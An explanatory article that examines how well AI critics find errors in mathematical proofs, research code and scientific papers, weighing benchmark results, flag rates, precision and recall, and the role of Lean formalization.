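Gehrunger offers two explanations. He thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him that they now do this before posting a draft, and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. The other possibility is that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may find it harder to spot errors in an AI-generated argument. In August and September, over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged the use of AI.

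Newer papers are more correct if authors are fixing errors, but they may contain as many errors as before if AI-written errors are harder for a model to detect. Both explanations could be true. Even if authors are fixing errors, the total number may have fallen by much less than the number reported, because an AI check removes the same errors that GPT-6.1 Sol was likely to report in the MathArena search and leaves those that models tend to miss. Having specialists check a random sample of papers from each period would help settle this, but it would be slow.

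A search for counterexamples also can't detect a bad proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. It would have missed the mistake in the proof of Castillo-Ramirez's Theorem 17, because the theorem itself still seemed to be true. It would probably also have missed the flaw that invalidated Guan and Yogev's SNARG argument, since it may still be possible to build a SNARG from LWE another way. If the counterexamples in the MathArena study are sound, its rates are better read as minimums for how many papers contain errors.

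### A few dozen papers and tens of thousands

Castillo-Ramirez himself confirmed all five flags in his small trial, which included real counterexamples to published theorems and the repairable mistake in his own paper. The MathArena results suggest that the AI he used may have missed other errors. He says only that he checked a few dozen papers. If he checked 36, then at MathArena's earlier rate of minor and major errors combined, about 13 would have had a false main theorem, and others might have had a faulty proof of a true one, but the AI flagged only five. The comparison is rough, because the papers he checked had been peer reviewed, while many arXiv papers have not, and he may have ignored minor slips that MathArena counted. But it is a reason to take seriously his warning that he doesn't know what the AI missed.

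In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an automated system over tens of thousands of arXiv papers. The system compared each paper's argument with one it produced independently and gave verdicts such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong". Rivin reports error rates of 11.4% in dynamical systems, 9.6% in numerical analysis and 6.1% in category theory, and suggests that the rates differ partly because fields vary in how much explicit calculation they involve.

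These are better described as flag rates. Rivin doesn't report how many flags a person confirmed, so we can't infer from these rates how many papers contain real errors. Suppose 5% of papers in dynamical systems contain a real error, and the system finds 60% of these while wrongly flagging 9% of the sound papers. It would flag about 11.5% of all papers, almost exactly what Rivin reports, but only about a quarter of the flagged papers would contain a real error. The rates could also differ between two fields because one field's arguments are harder for the model to check.

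Rivin lists errors in seven works by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but the model was also judged wrong in four of them. One of these four concerns infinite sums of powers of x. The system gave a counterexample with the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and correctly worked out that the sum equals (1 + x)/(1 − x³). But its answer also included the false claim that the gaps between these exponents are unbounded, when they are never larger than 2. A reader can catch this mistake in seconds, but someone who saw only the final count of errors would miss it.

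The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The number of papers is over 37,000 in the abstract and over 65,000 in the conclusion, while the table of fields adds up to 48,996. The error rate in category theory is 6.1% in some places and 0% in others. Rivin's scan shows that it is feasible to run a critic over a large part of the literature, but it is weak evidence of how many errors the literature contains. Five flags checked by a specialist are better evidence of precision than thousands of unchecked ones.

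### What formal proof checking adds

Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it cannot miss a gap as an AI critic can. If Guan and Yogev had tried to formalize their preprint in Lean, they would have had to prove that the shadows match for every random number. They could not have done so, and this would have exposed the gap even if nobody had suspected it.

The traditional drawback of formalization is the time and money it takes. Castillo-Ramirez considers it invaluable when every step needs checking, but says that formalizing every paper is slow and expensive, and that in most cases a certificate is more than mathematicians need. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* gives an example. Its author helped run a 2025 summer school on formalizing class field theory, a body of number theory from the early twentieth century. A year later, the formalization of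 the "local" half was nearly done, but that of the "global" half remained open.

AI is quickly reducing the work needed to formalize proofs. According to the same post, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced in June 2026 that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formalization of a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mohnblatt mentions that a colleague used language models to formalize one of his own recent papers. In December 2026, Google DeepMind released Formal Papers, a collection of mathematics and computer science papers that AI has translated into Lean. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites a count of 27,939 papers. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), points out that a person who formalized one paper a day would need 76 years to do as many.

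The project also uses formalization to find errors. When Gemini 4 could not prove a translated statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean verify it. According to 新智元, the records for 1,109 papers, about 4% of the total, list "refuted key results". In one paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems relied on the unstated assumption that a loss function (a measure of how badly a model fits) reaches its minimum. The AI gave a function that, like e⁻ˣ, approaches 0 as x grows but never reaches it, so it has no minimum. It then added the missing condition and proved the corrected version. In a paper on quantum computing, it found four possible discrepancies, none of which changed the algorithm or the conclusions about its running time.

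Both examples are repairable, like most of the counterexamples in the MathArena study. But a "refuted" result in Formal Papers may not be an error in the paper. Lean checks the counterexample against the AI's translation of the theorem, and if the translation is wrong, the refuted statement isn't the one in the paper. Radar Digital reports that Google DeepMind warns against treating discrepancies as errors in the original papers, since they can also come from implicit assumptions or mathematical conventions. Other AI agents reviewed the translations, and the project had not contacted the papers' authors. So the 1,109 records, like an AI critic's flags, are possible errors, and it isn't known what share are real. They are unusually good flags, because Lean has already verified the counterexample and the author only has to compare the translation with the original statement.

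The notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* states that the accepted proofs contain no placeholders for missing steps, but that people still need to check the statements being proved. Some of the proofs also depend on what the project calls megatheorems, known results that the AI adds as axioms because nobody has yet formalized them in the library. If the AI states one incorrectly, every proof that uses it is in doubt. The project records which papers depend on which megatheorems, so readers can at least see what a given proof assumes.

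| | AI critique | Formal proof checking |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 10 to 20 minutes for a Deep Review, plus the time to check its flags | Months or years by hand, much less with AI, plus the time to check the statements |
| If it reports an error | The error may be real or invented | The formal statement is false, but it may not match the paper |
| If it finds no error | Errors may remain anywhere | Every step follows from the axioms, but the statement or an added axiom may be wrong |

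The two methods also work together. Researchers who examined the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 found that some of the Lean code did not fully match the text. 新智元 reports that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich responded by building HumanLean, which uses AI to look for such differences and to trace the theorems and assumptions behind a proof. HumanLean is prone to the same false alarms and omissions as other AI critics, but its task is narrower than reviewing a whole paper because Lean's kernel has already checked the steps in between.

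The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and generalizing it until it becomes part of their shared knowledge. In their view, machine-checked proofs that nobody has absorbed do not add to that knowledge, and large numbers of them use up the limited attention that this process depends on. They are writing about AI-produced proofs, but false alarms take up the same attention.

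Their argument is more convincing about understanding than about correctness. Readers celebrated the SNARG preprint before anyone had publicly reported its flaw, which an AI critic found. But the critic's report didn't settle the matter until Jain and Jin had read the preprint and worked out that the flaw was fatal.

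## How well does AI find errors in code?

Code should be the easiest work for an AI to critique, because the author can often check a reported error by running the program. If the AI reports that a function for averaging a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, the author can try an empty list and find out in seconds. An input that makes the function crash proves the error is real, just as a counterexample disproves a claimed theorem. An AI that can run code can also discard some of its false alarms before anyone sees them.

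Research code often lacks such a test, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. An economist who writes a script to estimate the effect of a tax can't compare the output with the true effect. If the script computes the wrong quantity, it can still run and print a plausible number. *AI is writing more research code*, a World Bank article (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026), cites a benchmark of econometric tasks on which AI agents got 97% of results right when they could execute their code and correct it, compared with 79% when they could not. In every remaining failure, the code ran but returned wrong numbers.

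### How a merge can change an average

Suppose a researcher wants the average income of four households. She keeps facts about their villages, such as whether there is a clinic, in a second file, and combines, or "merges", the two files by village name. Surveyors visited the village of West twice, so the village file has two rows for it. Many data tools will pair each household in West with both rows and give no error message.

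| Household | Village | Income | Rows after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | East | 200 | 1 |
| 3 | West | 300 | 2 |
| 4 | West | 600 | 2 |

The true average is 1,200 / 4 = 300. After the merge, the six rows add up to 2,100, so the script calculates an average of 350. The script also counts the duplicates as extra data, so the standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty about an average) falls from about 108 to 85, making the wrong average look more precise.

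Anyone who reruns the script on the same files will also get 350, the figure in the published table. The result is therefore computationally reproducible, which in the World Bank's checks means that its staff can run the data and code provided and get exactly the published results. The researcher could have caught the mistake by adding a line or two of code to count the rows before and after the merge, but nothing in the output suggests that she needs to check.

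### Reproducible articles with coding errors

Singh and colleagues cite an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political science journals that found substantive coding errors in 26, although 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible. Human researchers, not an AI critic, found these errors through the Institute for Replication, which organizes researchers to recheck published studies. Brodeur (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reports that teams reran the code of 79 economics and 31 political science articles, tried alternative analyses and looked for mistakes. They spent an average of 13 working days on each article, though this varied widely.

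About 16 of the 110 articles did not reproduce. Even if all of these were among the 26 with coding errors, about ten articles with errors would still have reproduced. Some of the errors did not change the conclusions. The major ones included many duplicated observations, as in the household example, and treatment labels that were wrong for many or all of the people studied. In other cases the code used a different statistical model from the one described in the article.

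Brodeur thinks the audit probably undercounts errors. The teams may have missed some, and only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it. Merges usually happen during cleaning, so if the household researcher had published only her final file, an outsider would have seen six rows and had to work out that two should not be there. The journals also had unusually strict data-sharing rules, so the reproducibility rate is probably lower elsewhere.

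Journals and institutions mostly check whether a paper's data and code reproduce its results. Only one in five packages of data and code submitted to the World Bank reproduces on first review, and the average package goes through more than two rounds of revision. But a package would still pass if an error in its code produced the reported figure of 350 when the correct figure was 300.

Such errors can affect decisions outside academia. City Journal describes a 2021 study of how clusters of inventors affect innovation that had helped a charity decide what to fund. The charity hired the economist Michael Wiebe to extend the study, and he found technical and coding errors in it. Correcting them undermined the study's conclusions. The *American Economic Review*, which had published the study, accepted his comment.

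### Can AI find these errors?

In 2024, AI assistance seems to have made researchers worse at finding coding errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published study, look for coding errors and propose further checks. At each event where the teams worked, two of the studies contained errors that the organizers had already found but not made public.

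| Team | Share that reproduced the results | Finding coding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 94% | Found the most major errors |
| AI-assisted | 91% | Found significantly fewer major errors than human-only teams |
| AI-led | 37% | Found fewer errors of every kind than the other teams |

ChatGPT may have pointed the assisted teams towards the wrong things, or they may have read the code less carefully because they had its help. Participants also became co-authors regardless of how well they did, so they had less reason to persist than someone whose own paper was at stake.

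The result is weak evidence about current models. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well AI critics find errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The benchmark includes errors outside the analysis as well as in it. The 99% also applies only to papers with a single known error. Models find a smaller share when a paper contains several, as some of the studies in Brodeur's audit did. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found the critics' stated confidence too poorly calibrated for researchers to rely on when deciding which papers need a human check.

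Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied an automated workflow to 4,452 packages of data and code from five leading economics journals. For 3,460 of them (78%), it flagged discrepancies with the findings published in the article or its appendix. This share is not comparable with the share of articles with coding errors in Brodeur's audit, which was about a third as large, because a discrepancy could be a mistyped number in an appendix or a difference between software versions. At an hour per article, a specialist would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to judge all the flagged articles.

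Comparing a package's output with the published numbers also misses the error in the household example, because both numbers would be 350. To find it, someone has to compute the average independently. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this with AI agents. The agents receive the original data and a description of the methods, but not the paper, its results or its code. They write the analysis from scratch, and the system compares their results with the published ones cell by cell and tries to trace the cause of each difference.

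An agent that merged the household files correctly would get 300 and expose the problem. A mismatch could also mean that the agent made a mistake or that the description was too vague to follow. Human teams face the same ambiguity. In Brodeur's audit, teams rewrote 23 analyses in different software and found major differences in three and minor ones in ten.

Outsiders can test claims of error only if the critic's own code is available. In October 2026 an anonymous author published an AI audit of research by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Two AI agents tried to replicate the analysis, a third checked the results, and the audit alleged a number of problems. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) notes that the anonymous author shared no code or data. Zucman replied that his and Saez's code and data were public and that other researchers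 had scrutinized them for years. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is hopeful about AI replication in general, thought the missing code was reason enough to ignore the audit. The main advantage of flagging errors in code is that readers can rerun the analysis to find out which claims are true, and they could not do that without the audit's code.

### The World Bank's review agent

Before AI coding tools were available, Singh and colleagues' team at the World Bank organized rounds in which researchers reviewed each other's code using checklists. About 15 people took part each quarter, and finding time was difficult. The team has since turned the checklists into more than 60 checks in a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for an AI agent. A researcher can run it whenever her code is ready.

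The review has two phases. In the first, the researcher confirms that the folder contains no confidential data, and the agent reads the code and documentation. It doesn't open data, run scripts or edit files. Its report gives each problem's location, how seriously it could affect the research, and whether the agent could fix it.

- **Yes** means a mechanical fix that the agent can make once the researcher approves it.
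- **Conditional** means that the agent first needs a fact or decision from the researcher.
- **No** means that the fix requires an analytical judgment, such as which people to include in the sample.

In the second phase, the researcher chooses which problems to fix. The agent makes the approved changes in Git, a system that records every edit, so she can inspect and reverse them.

Singh and colleagues tested the skill on a small made-up package with three errors that produce no error message. One was a type of merge that runs even when identifiers are not unique and can match the wrong records. Another was a command that deletes all but the first record with each identifier. In the third, a comment described standard errors that allow for similarities between people in the same village, but the code calculated a different kind. The agent rated all three as high severity and also found a file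 path that would work on only one computer. This shows that the skill can catch errors that its checklists cover, but three planted errors are far too few to estimate what share of errors it would catch in real projects.

Because the agent only reads, it can't damage the analysis during the review, but it also can't count rows. In the household example, it could warn that village names might not be unique, but the researcher would have to check the data herself. The design also leaves analytical decisions to her, though she could still approve every proposed fix without reading it.

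### Why OpenAI's code reviewer stays quiet

Software companies use AI critics on a much larger scale. Their engineers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change joins the shared code. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review across the company's internal projects was often measured in hours, which makes automating the review appealing.

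Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding agent. It reviews every pull request inside the company, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 a day from outside. The team deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, because engineers stop using a tool that is slow or raises too many false alarms. They wanted the reviewer to report a possible bug only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. In simplified notation, the value of a flag is

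pS − V − (1 − p)F.

Let p be the probability that the flag is right, S the time saved by catching the bug, V the time spent checking the flag, and F the further time wasted by a false alarm. As a made-up example, suppose that checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5.

| If the flag is right, it saves | Worth reporting when p is above |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3% |
| 1 hour | 23% |
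| 5 minutes | Never |

The last row shows why a reviewer can be right and still be a nuisance. Reading a comment about a typo may take more time than the typo would ever waste. The first row has a different implication for research, where a mistake can invalidate months of work. An author checking her main result should want to see flags that would annoy an engineer making a routine change. OpenAI's reviewer allows for this to some extent, since users can tell it to report only the most certain and critical problems or as many as possible.

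Precision and recall can sometimes improve together. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. Training it for code review helped further. They say earlier work such as CriticGPT shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use.

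### A comment acted on is not always a real bug

When OpenAI's reviewer leaves a comment, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases. This rate can differ from the reviewer's precision, the share of its comments that are correct, because an author can accept a wrong comment or ignore a correct one about a bug too minor to fix. Suppose authors act on 53 of 100 comments. If 10% of the accepted comments are wrong and 30% of the ignored ones are correct, the precision is about 62%. If 30% of the accepted comments are wrong and only 5% of the ignored ones are correct, it is about 39%. Codex often helped authors make the changes, so acting on a comment may take little effort and involve little checking.

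The acceptance rate for the reviewer's comments was 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% on those written by people. The gap may arise because the reviewer is less accurate on AI-written code, or because people respond differently to comments on code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues interpret the figures as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. They also tested its recall on bugs that code authors had confirmed, and found that recall fell faster on AI-written code when the reviewer had less compute. An earlier AI reviewer had flagged these bugs, so the test can't measure recall on bugs that the earlier reviewer missed.

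*The Verification Stack* (2026), from the coding-agent company OpenHands, uses the words "precision" and "recall" for measures of acceptance. Precision is the share of the company's review bot's suggestions that end up in the final code, as judged by another model. Pull requests on which the bot makes no suggestions count as perfect precision. If the bot made no suggestions on 40 of 100 pull requests, and half of its suggestions on each of the other 60 ended up in the final code, its average precision would be 70%. Recall is the share of all accepted suggestions, from people or the bot, that the bot made, so a bug that nobody noticed doesn't lower it.

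OpenHands also reports that the average time to complete a pull request has fallen by 58% since it introduced the bot. This benefits engineers, but it doesn't show whether the code contains fewer bugs, and reviews could be faster partly because people check less.

Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer completed pull requests at OpenAI later needed a bug fix, though they give no figures and other changes at the company could have contributed. They also warn that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety. Later bug fixes are a reasonable measure of code quality for software that crashes or annoys its users when it fails. They would be a poor measure for the household survey, because the script would keep returning 350 and nobody would have a reason to fix it.

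## How well does AI find errors in scientific papers?

AI critics are now good at finding contradictions within a paper, but much less reliable when the evidence is somewhere else or missing altogether. A reader needs only the paper itself to redo a sum or compare a number in the text with the same number in a table. To check a citation, she has to open the cited paper. To find out whether the researchers left out a measurement that undermined their result, she may have to ask them.

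### Errors in 2,500 machine-learning papers

*To Err Is Human*, released in December 2025, ran an AI checker over 2,500 papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. The checker looks only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculation, and ignores novelty, experimental design and writing quality. GPT-5 reads the PDF and lists possible mistakes. A second GPT-5 call rechecks each one, drops those it classifies as false alarms, and marks as "substantive" any that could change a result or confuse a typical reader. Further steps sort the mistakes by type and suggest fixes. The process costs less than $0.50 per paper.

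The checker could raise some flags just by comparing parts of a paper, such as one that described 500 optimization steps on page 5 and 1,000 in a table on page 10. Other flags required outside knowledge. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the real figure was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the real figure in training. In a paper on optimal control, the checker found an invalid step in a proof, and the human reviewer confirmed that the mistake undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

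The checker flagged an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Nobody checked most of these flags. The 83.2% precision was measured on only 60 papers. If it held for all 2,500, about 2,000 of the roughly 11,650 flags would be false alarms.

The 83.2% precision may not hold for all the papers checked. The researchers drew their 60 papers from the roughly 27% in which the checker had flagged at least one substantive mistake. Precision is higher on work with more errors, so if these papers had more errors than the rest, 83.2% overstates the checker's precision elsewhere. The researchers also judged their own system's flags themselves. They measured the 60% recall by planting errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. They knew these papers well enough to plant convincing errors, but five papers are a small sample for a claim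 about a whole field.

Many of the false alarms came from converting PDFs to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root, so a correct rate of 1/√n became 1/n and the checker reported an error. In another case, the checker flagged the letter Z for a list of probabilities, although the paper had defined the notation. The researchers found conversion errors fairly easy to recognize from the checker's reasoning.

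The suggested fixes were less reliable than the flags. The checker proposed 207 fixes for 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of the fixes were correct and sufficient. The abstract says the checker can correctly fix 75.8% of the mistakes, but that is the share of proposed fixes that worked. The checker correctly fixed 65% of all 240 mistakes. An author who accepted every proposed fix for these confirmed mistakes would get a wrong or insufficient one about a quarter of the time.

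### Are papers getting worse?

Flags per paper rose from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, and from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025. *To Err Is Human* presents this as evidence that the number of errors is growing.

The trend depends partly on how much of each paper the checker reads. NeurIPS required appendices in the main PDF only from 2024, so recent files often contain extra pages of proofs to check. The researchers therefore reran the checker on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. The count still rose, so longer appendices can't be the whole explanation at NeurIPS. But those ten pages could contain more formulas than they used to, and the precision figure isn't broken down by year. If the checker raises a constant number of false alarms per formula, papers with more formulas would get more flags even if they were written just as carefully.

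### Benchmarks since May 2025

In May 2025, o3 had the best recall on SPOT, a test by Son and colleagues. It found 21.1% of the errors, about twice the share found by the next model. That score is now mainly of historical interest, and it was low partly because SPOT includes 27 duplicated or manipulated figures, none of which o3 found in four attempts. The model was also inconsistent, finding 38% of all the errors at least once over four attempts, so a single run missed many that it was able to find.

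FLAWS, the set of planted errors by Xi and colleagues, followed in November 2025. GPT 5 scored 39.1% with ten guesses per paper, but its first guess was right only 9% of the time. The way the test was built also kept scores down. Two models wrote more than 13,000 errors, and each model then searched the altered papers for its own errors, knowing that each paper contained one. The team discarded every error that the model found. Only about 5% of GPT 5's errors passed all the filters, so the score measures recall on errors that at least one search had already missed.

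In a second search, GPT 5 found 31% of the errors that it had planted and then missed the first time. The second search used a different prompt and counted matches more leniently, so the figure doesn't cleanly measure how much the model varies between runs. Still, a single search that finds nothing should give an author only weak reassurance.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found almost all of his first set, so he made the errors subtler, often by deleting information. GPT-5.5 then caught 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught 30. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were right. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments too. Running the same model three times added nothing, unlike in SPOT,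 but combining all the systems raised the total to 93.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed of these tests. The team planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all newer than the training data of the models tested. There were four types of error, and each could be subtle, clear or blatant. Mathematical errors, for example, ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to an equation with impossible units. Of the 12 systems tested, the team's own, Skepthical, did best on astrophysics, with 71%, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best on machine learning, with 81%.

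| Test | Errors | Best recall | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, May 2025 | 91 acknowledged errors in ten fields | 21% | Includes many duplicated figures |
| FLAWS, November 2025 | 713 planted, machine learning | 39% | Easy errors removed, ten guesses allowed |
| *To Err Is Human*, December 2025 | 90 planted, machine learning | 60% | The team's own papers |
| Litvak, 2026 | 100 planted, psychology | 71% | Many deletions, no penalty for extra comments |
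| Zubeldia and colleagues, November 2026 | 357 planted, astrophysics and machine learning | 71% and 81% | Includes blatant errors |

The rise in the recall column comes partly from better models and partly from easier errors or looser scoring, so it is not a record of steady progress. For example, the filters in FLAWS would probably have removed a blatant error that counted in the last test. Running successive models on one benchmark gives better evidence of progress, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott did this with economics papers. Recall there more than tripled in 18 months, and the lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

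### How much the instructions matter

Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request to write a referee report. They also gave each model a 978-line prompt explaining what to check.

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
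| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |

With the short prompt, the best and worst models were about 50 percentage points apart. The long prompt roughly halved the gap on astrophysics and reduced it to 30 points on machine learning. The prompt's effect was clearest for Gemini, which found one of the 42 mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers when asked simply for a referee report, and 19 with the long prompt. The same model found more than half of the proof errors in Google's own test, where it was asked to look for errors. A model may therefore do poorly because of how the request was worded. Xi and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2023, when GPT-4 was better at finding flaws if asked to look for them than if asked to review the paper.

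The instructions also determined whether a model used its tools. The team ran Claude Code, an agent that can execute programs and download papers, with both prompts. With the short prompt, it read each astrophysics PDF and replied. With the long one, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts, though it still never downloaded a cited paper, and its recall rose by 32 points.

A concise prompt can work at least as well as a longer one. Concise instructions raised GPT-5.5's recall on astrophysics to 69%, within two points of Skepthical, which uses models from three companies and runs separate checks on mathematics, numbers and citations. Good instructions therefore remove most of Skepthical's advantage over a single model.

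Training a model on human reviews didn't help. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found under 2% of the errors even in papers from machine learning, the field it was trained on. Its size is probably part of the reason, but training on reviews can also teach a model to write like a referee without teaching it to find mistakes.

### Which errors AI finds and misses

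The audit lets readers compare error types within the same papers. These are the results for GPT-5.5 with the long prompt and for Skepthical.

| Planted error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General, such as a conclusion that contradicts the abstract | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
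| Citations | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |

AI critics are best at checking **arithmetic and numerical consistency**, because a short program can do it using only what is in the paper. Claude Code with the long prompt found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, more than any other system.

The systems catch a high share of errors in **formulas**, but their mathematical flags are the least trustworthy. When they reviewed unaltered copies of the papers, the audit classified 30% of the mathematical flags on astrophysics papers and 67% of those on machine-learning papers as false, compared with 3% of the general flags. Most systems had an overall false-alarm rate below 10%, but that average is little help in deciding whether to believe a flag about an equation.

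These rates are uncertain. Only flags that made a clear claim counted, and the judges could call a flag ambiguous instead of false, so a false-alarm rate of 5% does not mean a precision of 95%. The judges were all AI models or programs. For mathematics, the judge was Skepthical's own mathematics module, which could favour Skepthical and may also have rejected valid flags that it could not confirm.

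A model's ability to find **citation errors** depends on what it already knows. GPT-5.5 found 58% of them in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics. The team thinks models know the machine-learning literature better, and more of the planted errors there were ones that anyone familiar with the field would notice, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper. Skepthical, which has to open the cited papers, had similar recall in both fields. A critic that reads the sources is most useful to authors in small fields, whose literature a model is unlikely to know well.

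**Figures** were a weakness of the reasoning models in SPOT. GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated figures and o3 found none, although o3 did far better on proofs. Later models may be better at finding errors in figures, but their higher scores are little evidence of that, because three of the four later tests contain few errors that can be found only by looking at an image.

**Missing information** is even harder to find. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, he removed the details of preregistration (a public plan filed before the data are collected) and the statement that the researchers had reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. To notice an omission, a critic has to know what the paper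 should have included, whereas it can find a contradiction by comparing two passages.

**Fabricated data** may leave no trace in the text. If someone invents a table whose totals add up and whose numbers match the abstract, a consistency check will not catch it. SPOT's manipulated images are the closest these tests come to fraud, but SPOT excludes cases that required comparison with another paper or outside data. Good scores on planted mistakes are therefore not evidence that an AI critic would catch careful fraud.

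A wrong value in a reference table is also hard to spot, because nothing on the page contradicts it. One way to find such errors is to predict what the value should be. Qu, Kearsley and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the boiling points of organic compounds from a sketch of the molecule. Its predictions were typically within 6 kelvin, so an entry that is 100 kelvin away is worth checking, and the team reports that the model could identify errors. The older *Corrected Values for Boiling Points and Enthalpies of Vaporization of Elements* applied neural networks to handbooks. An earlier use of the method had found variations of 10% to 900% in tables of the elements' properties. The researchers then checked the values the method favoured against the original literature, because a large gap between prediction and record can mean an unusual substance as well as a wrong number. These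 networks can detect errors that reading would miss, though they can't read a paper or explain what is wrong with it.

### Design errors in medical studies

Most of the tests above provide little evidence about how well AI finds flaws in study design. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments because experts often disagree about them. Medical trials are an exception because the field has widely accepted rules, such as assigning patients to groups at random.

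A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California tested 15 models on errors of this kind and posted the results as a preprint on medRxiv in autumn 2026. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, the team reused a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers assessed three clinical papers without knowing that they contained deliberate errors. The reviewers had found 27% of the errors, while the models found between 53% and 96%, with Claude Opus 5.5 finding the most.

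The old papers and their answers could have been in the models' training data. The team therefore added randomized trials published in 2026 that had the same 14 types of error (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, in Russian). Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in this newer set, so memorization is unlikely to explain its score. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%. Average review times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes across models.

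The gap is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that AI finds three or four times as many errors as peer review does. The 27% is an average for one reviewer, and journals usually ask more than one. Three reviewers who each found 27% independently would find 61% together, though the total would be lower in practice because they would overlap on the obvious errors. The reviewers also had no reason to suspect a test. If the models were told to look for methodological errors, the models had an easier task, and the astrophysics results suggest how much such instructions can matter.

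The scoring has two other possible weaknesses. Fable 5 and Opus 5 judged the reviews, and both are made by Anthropic, which also makes the winning model. They worked blind and from a fixed answer key, which limits any favouritism. The scoring also doesn't penalise false alarms, so a critic that accused every trial of all 14 errors would score 100%.

The 14 known types may also explain why the models did so well. Checking whether a trial describes its randomization or ethical approval is close to working through a list the models know. The same approach might have caught the missing statements in Litvak's psychology papers if someone had told the critics to look for them. Гоменюк, a medical journalist, adds that a fault in the manuscript does not necessarily mean a fault in the study, and recommends treating the models more like a spellchecker than a substitute for reviewers.

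### Screening the literature in bulk

The scan in *To Err Is Human* would have cost under $1,250 for all 2,500 papers, at less than $0.50 each. Checking its 11,650 flags would cost far more, because a specialist spending ten minutes on each would need about a year of full-time work. Anyone who screens papers in bulk is therefore strongly tempted to publish the flags unchecked.

A project published on Casey Handmer's website in November 2026 used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for mistakes in astrophysics papers and announced 872 "major errors". Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, examined the claims with Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia. The announcement mentioned an audit of 50,000 papers, but the project searched most of them only for warning signs such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 errors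 came from a closer look at 659 papers.

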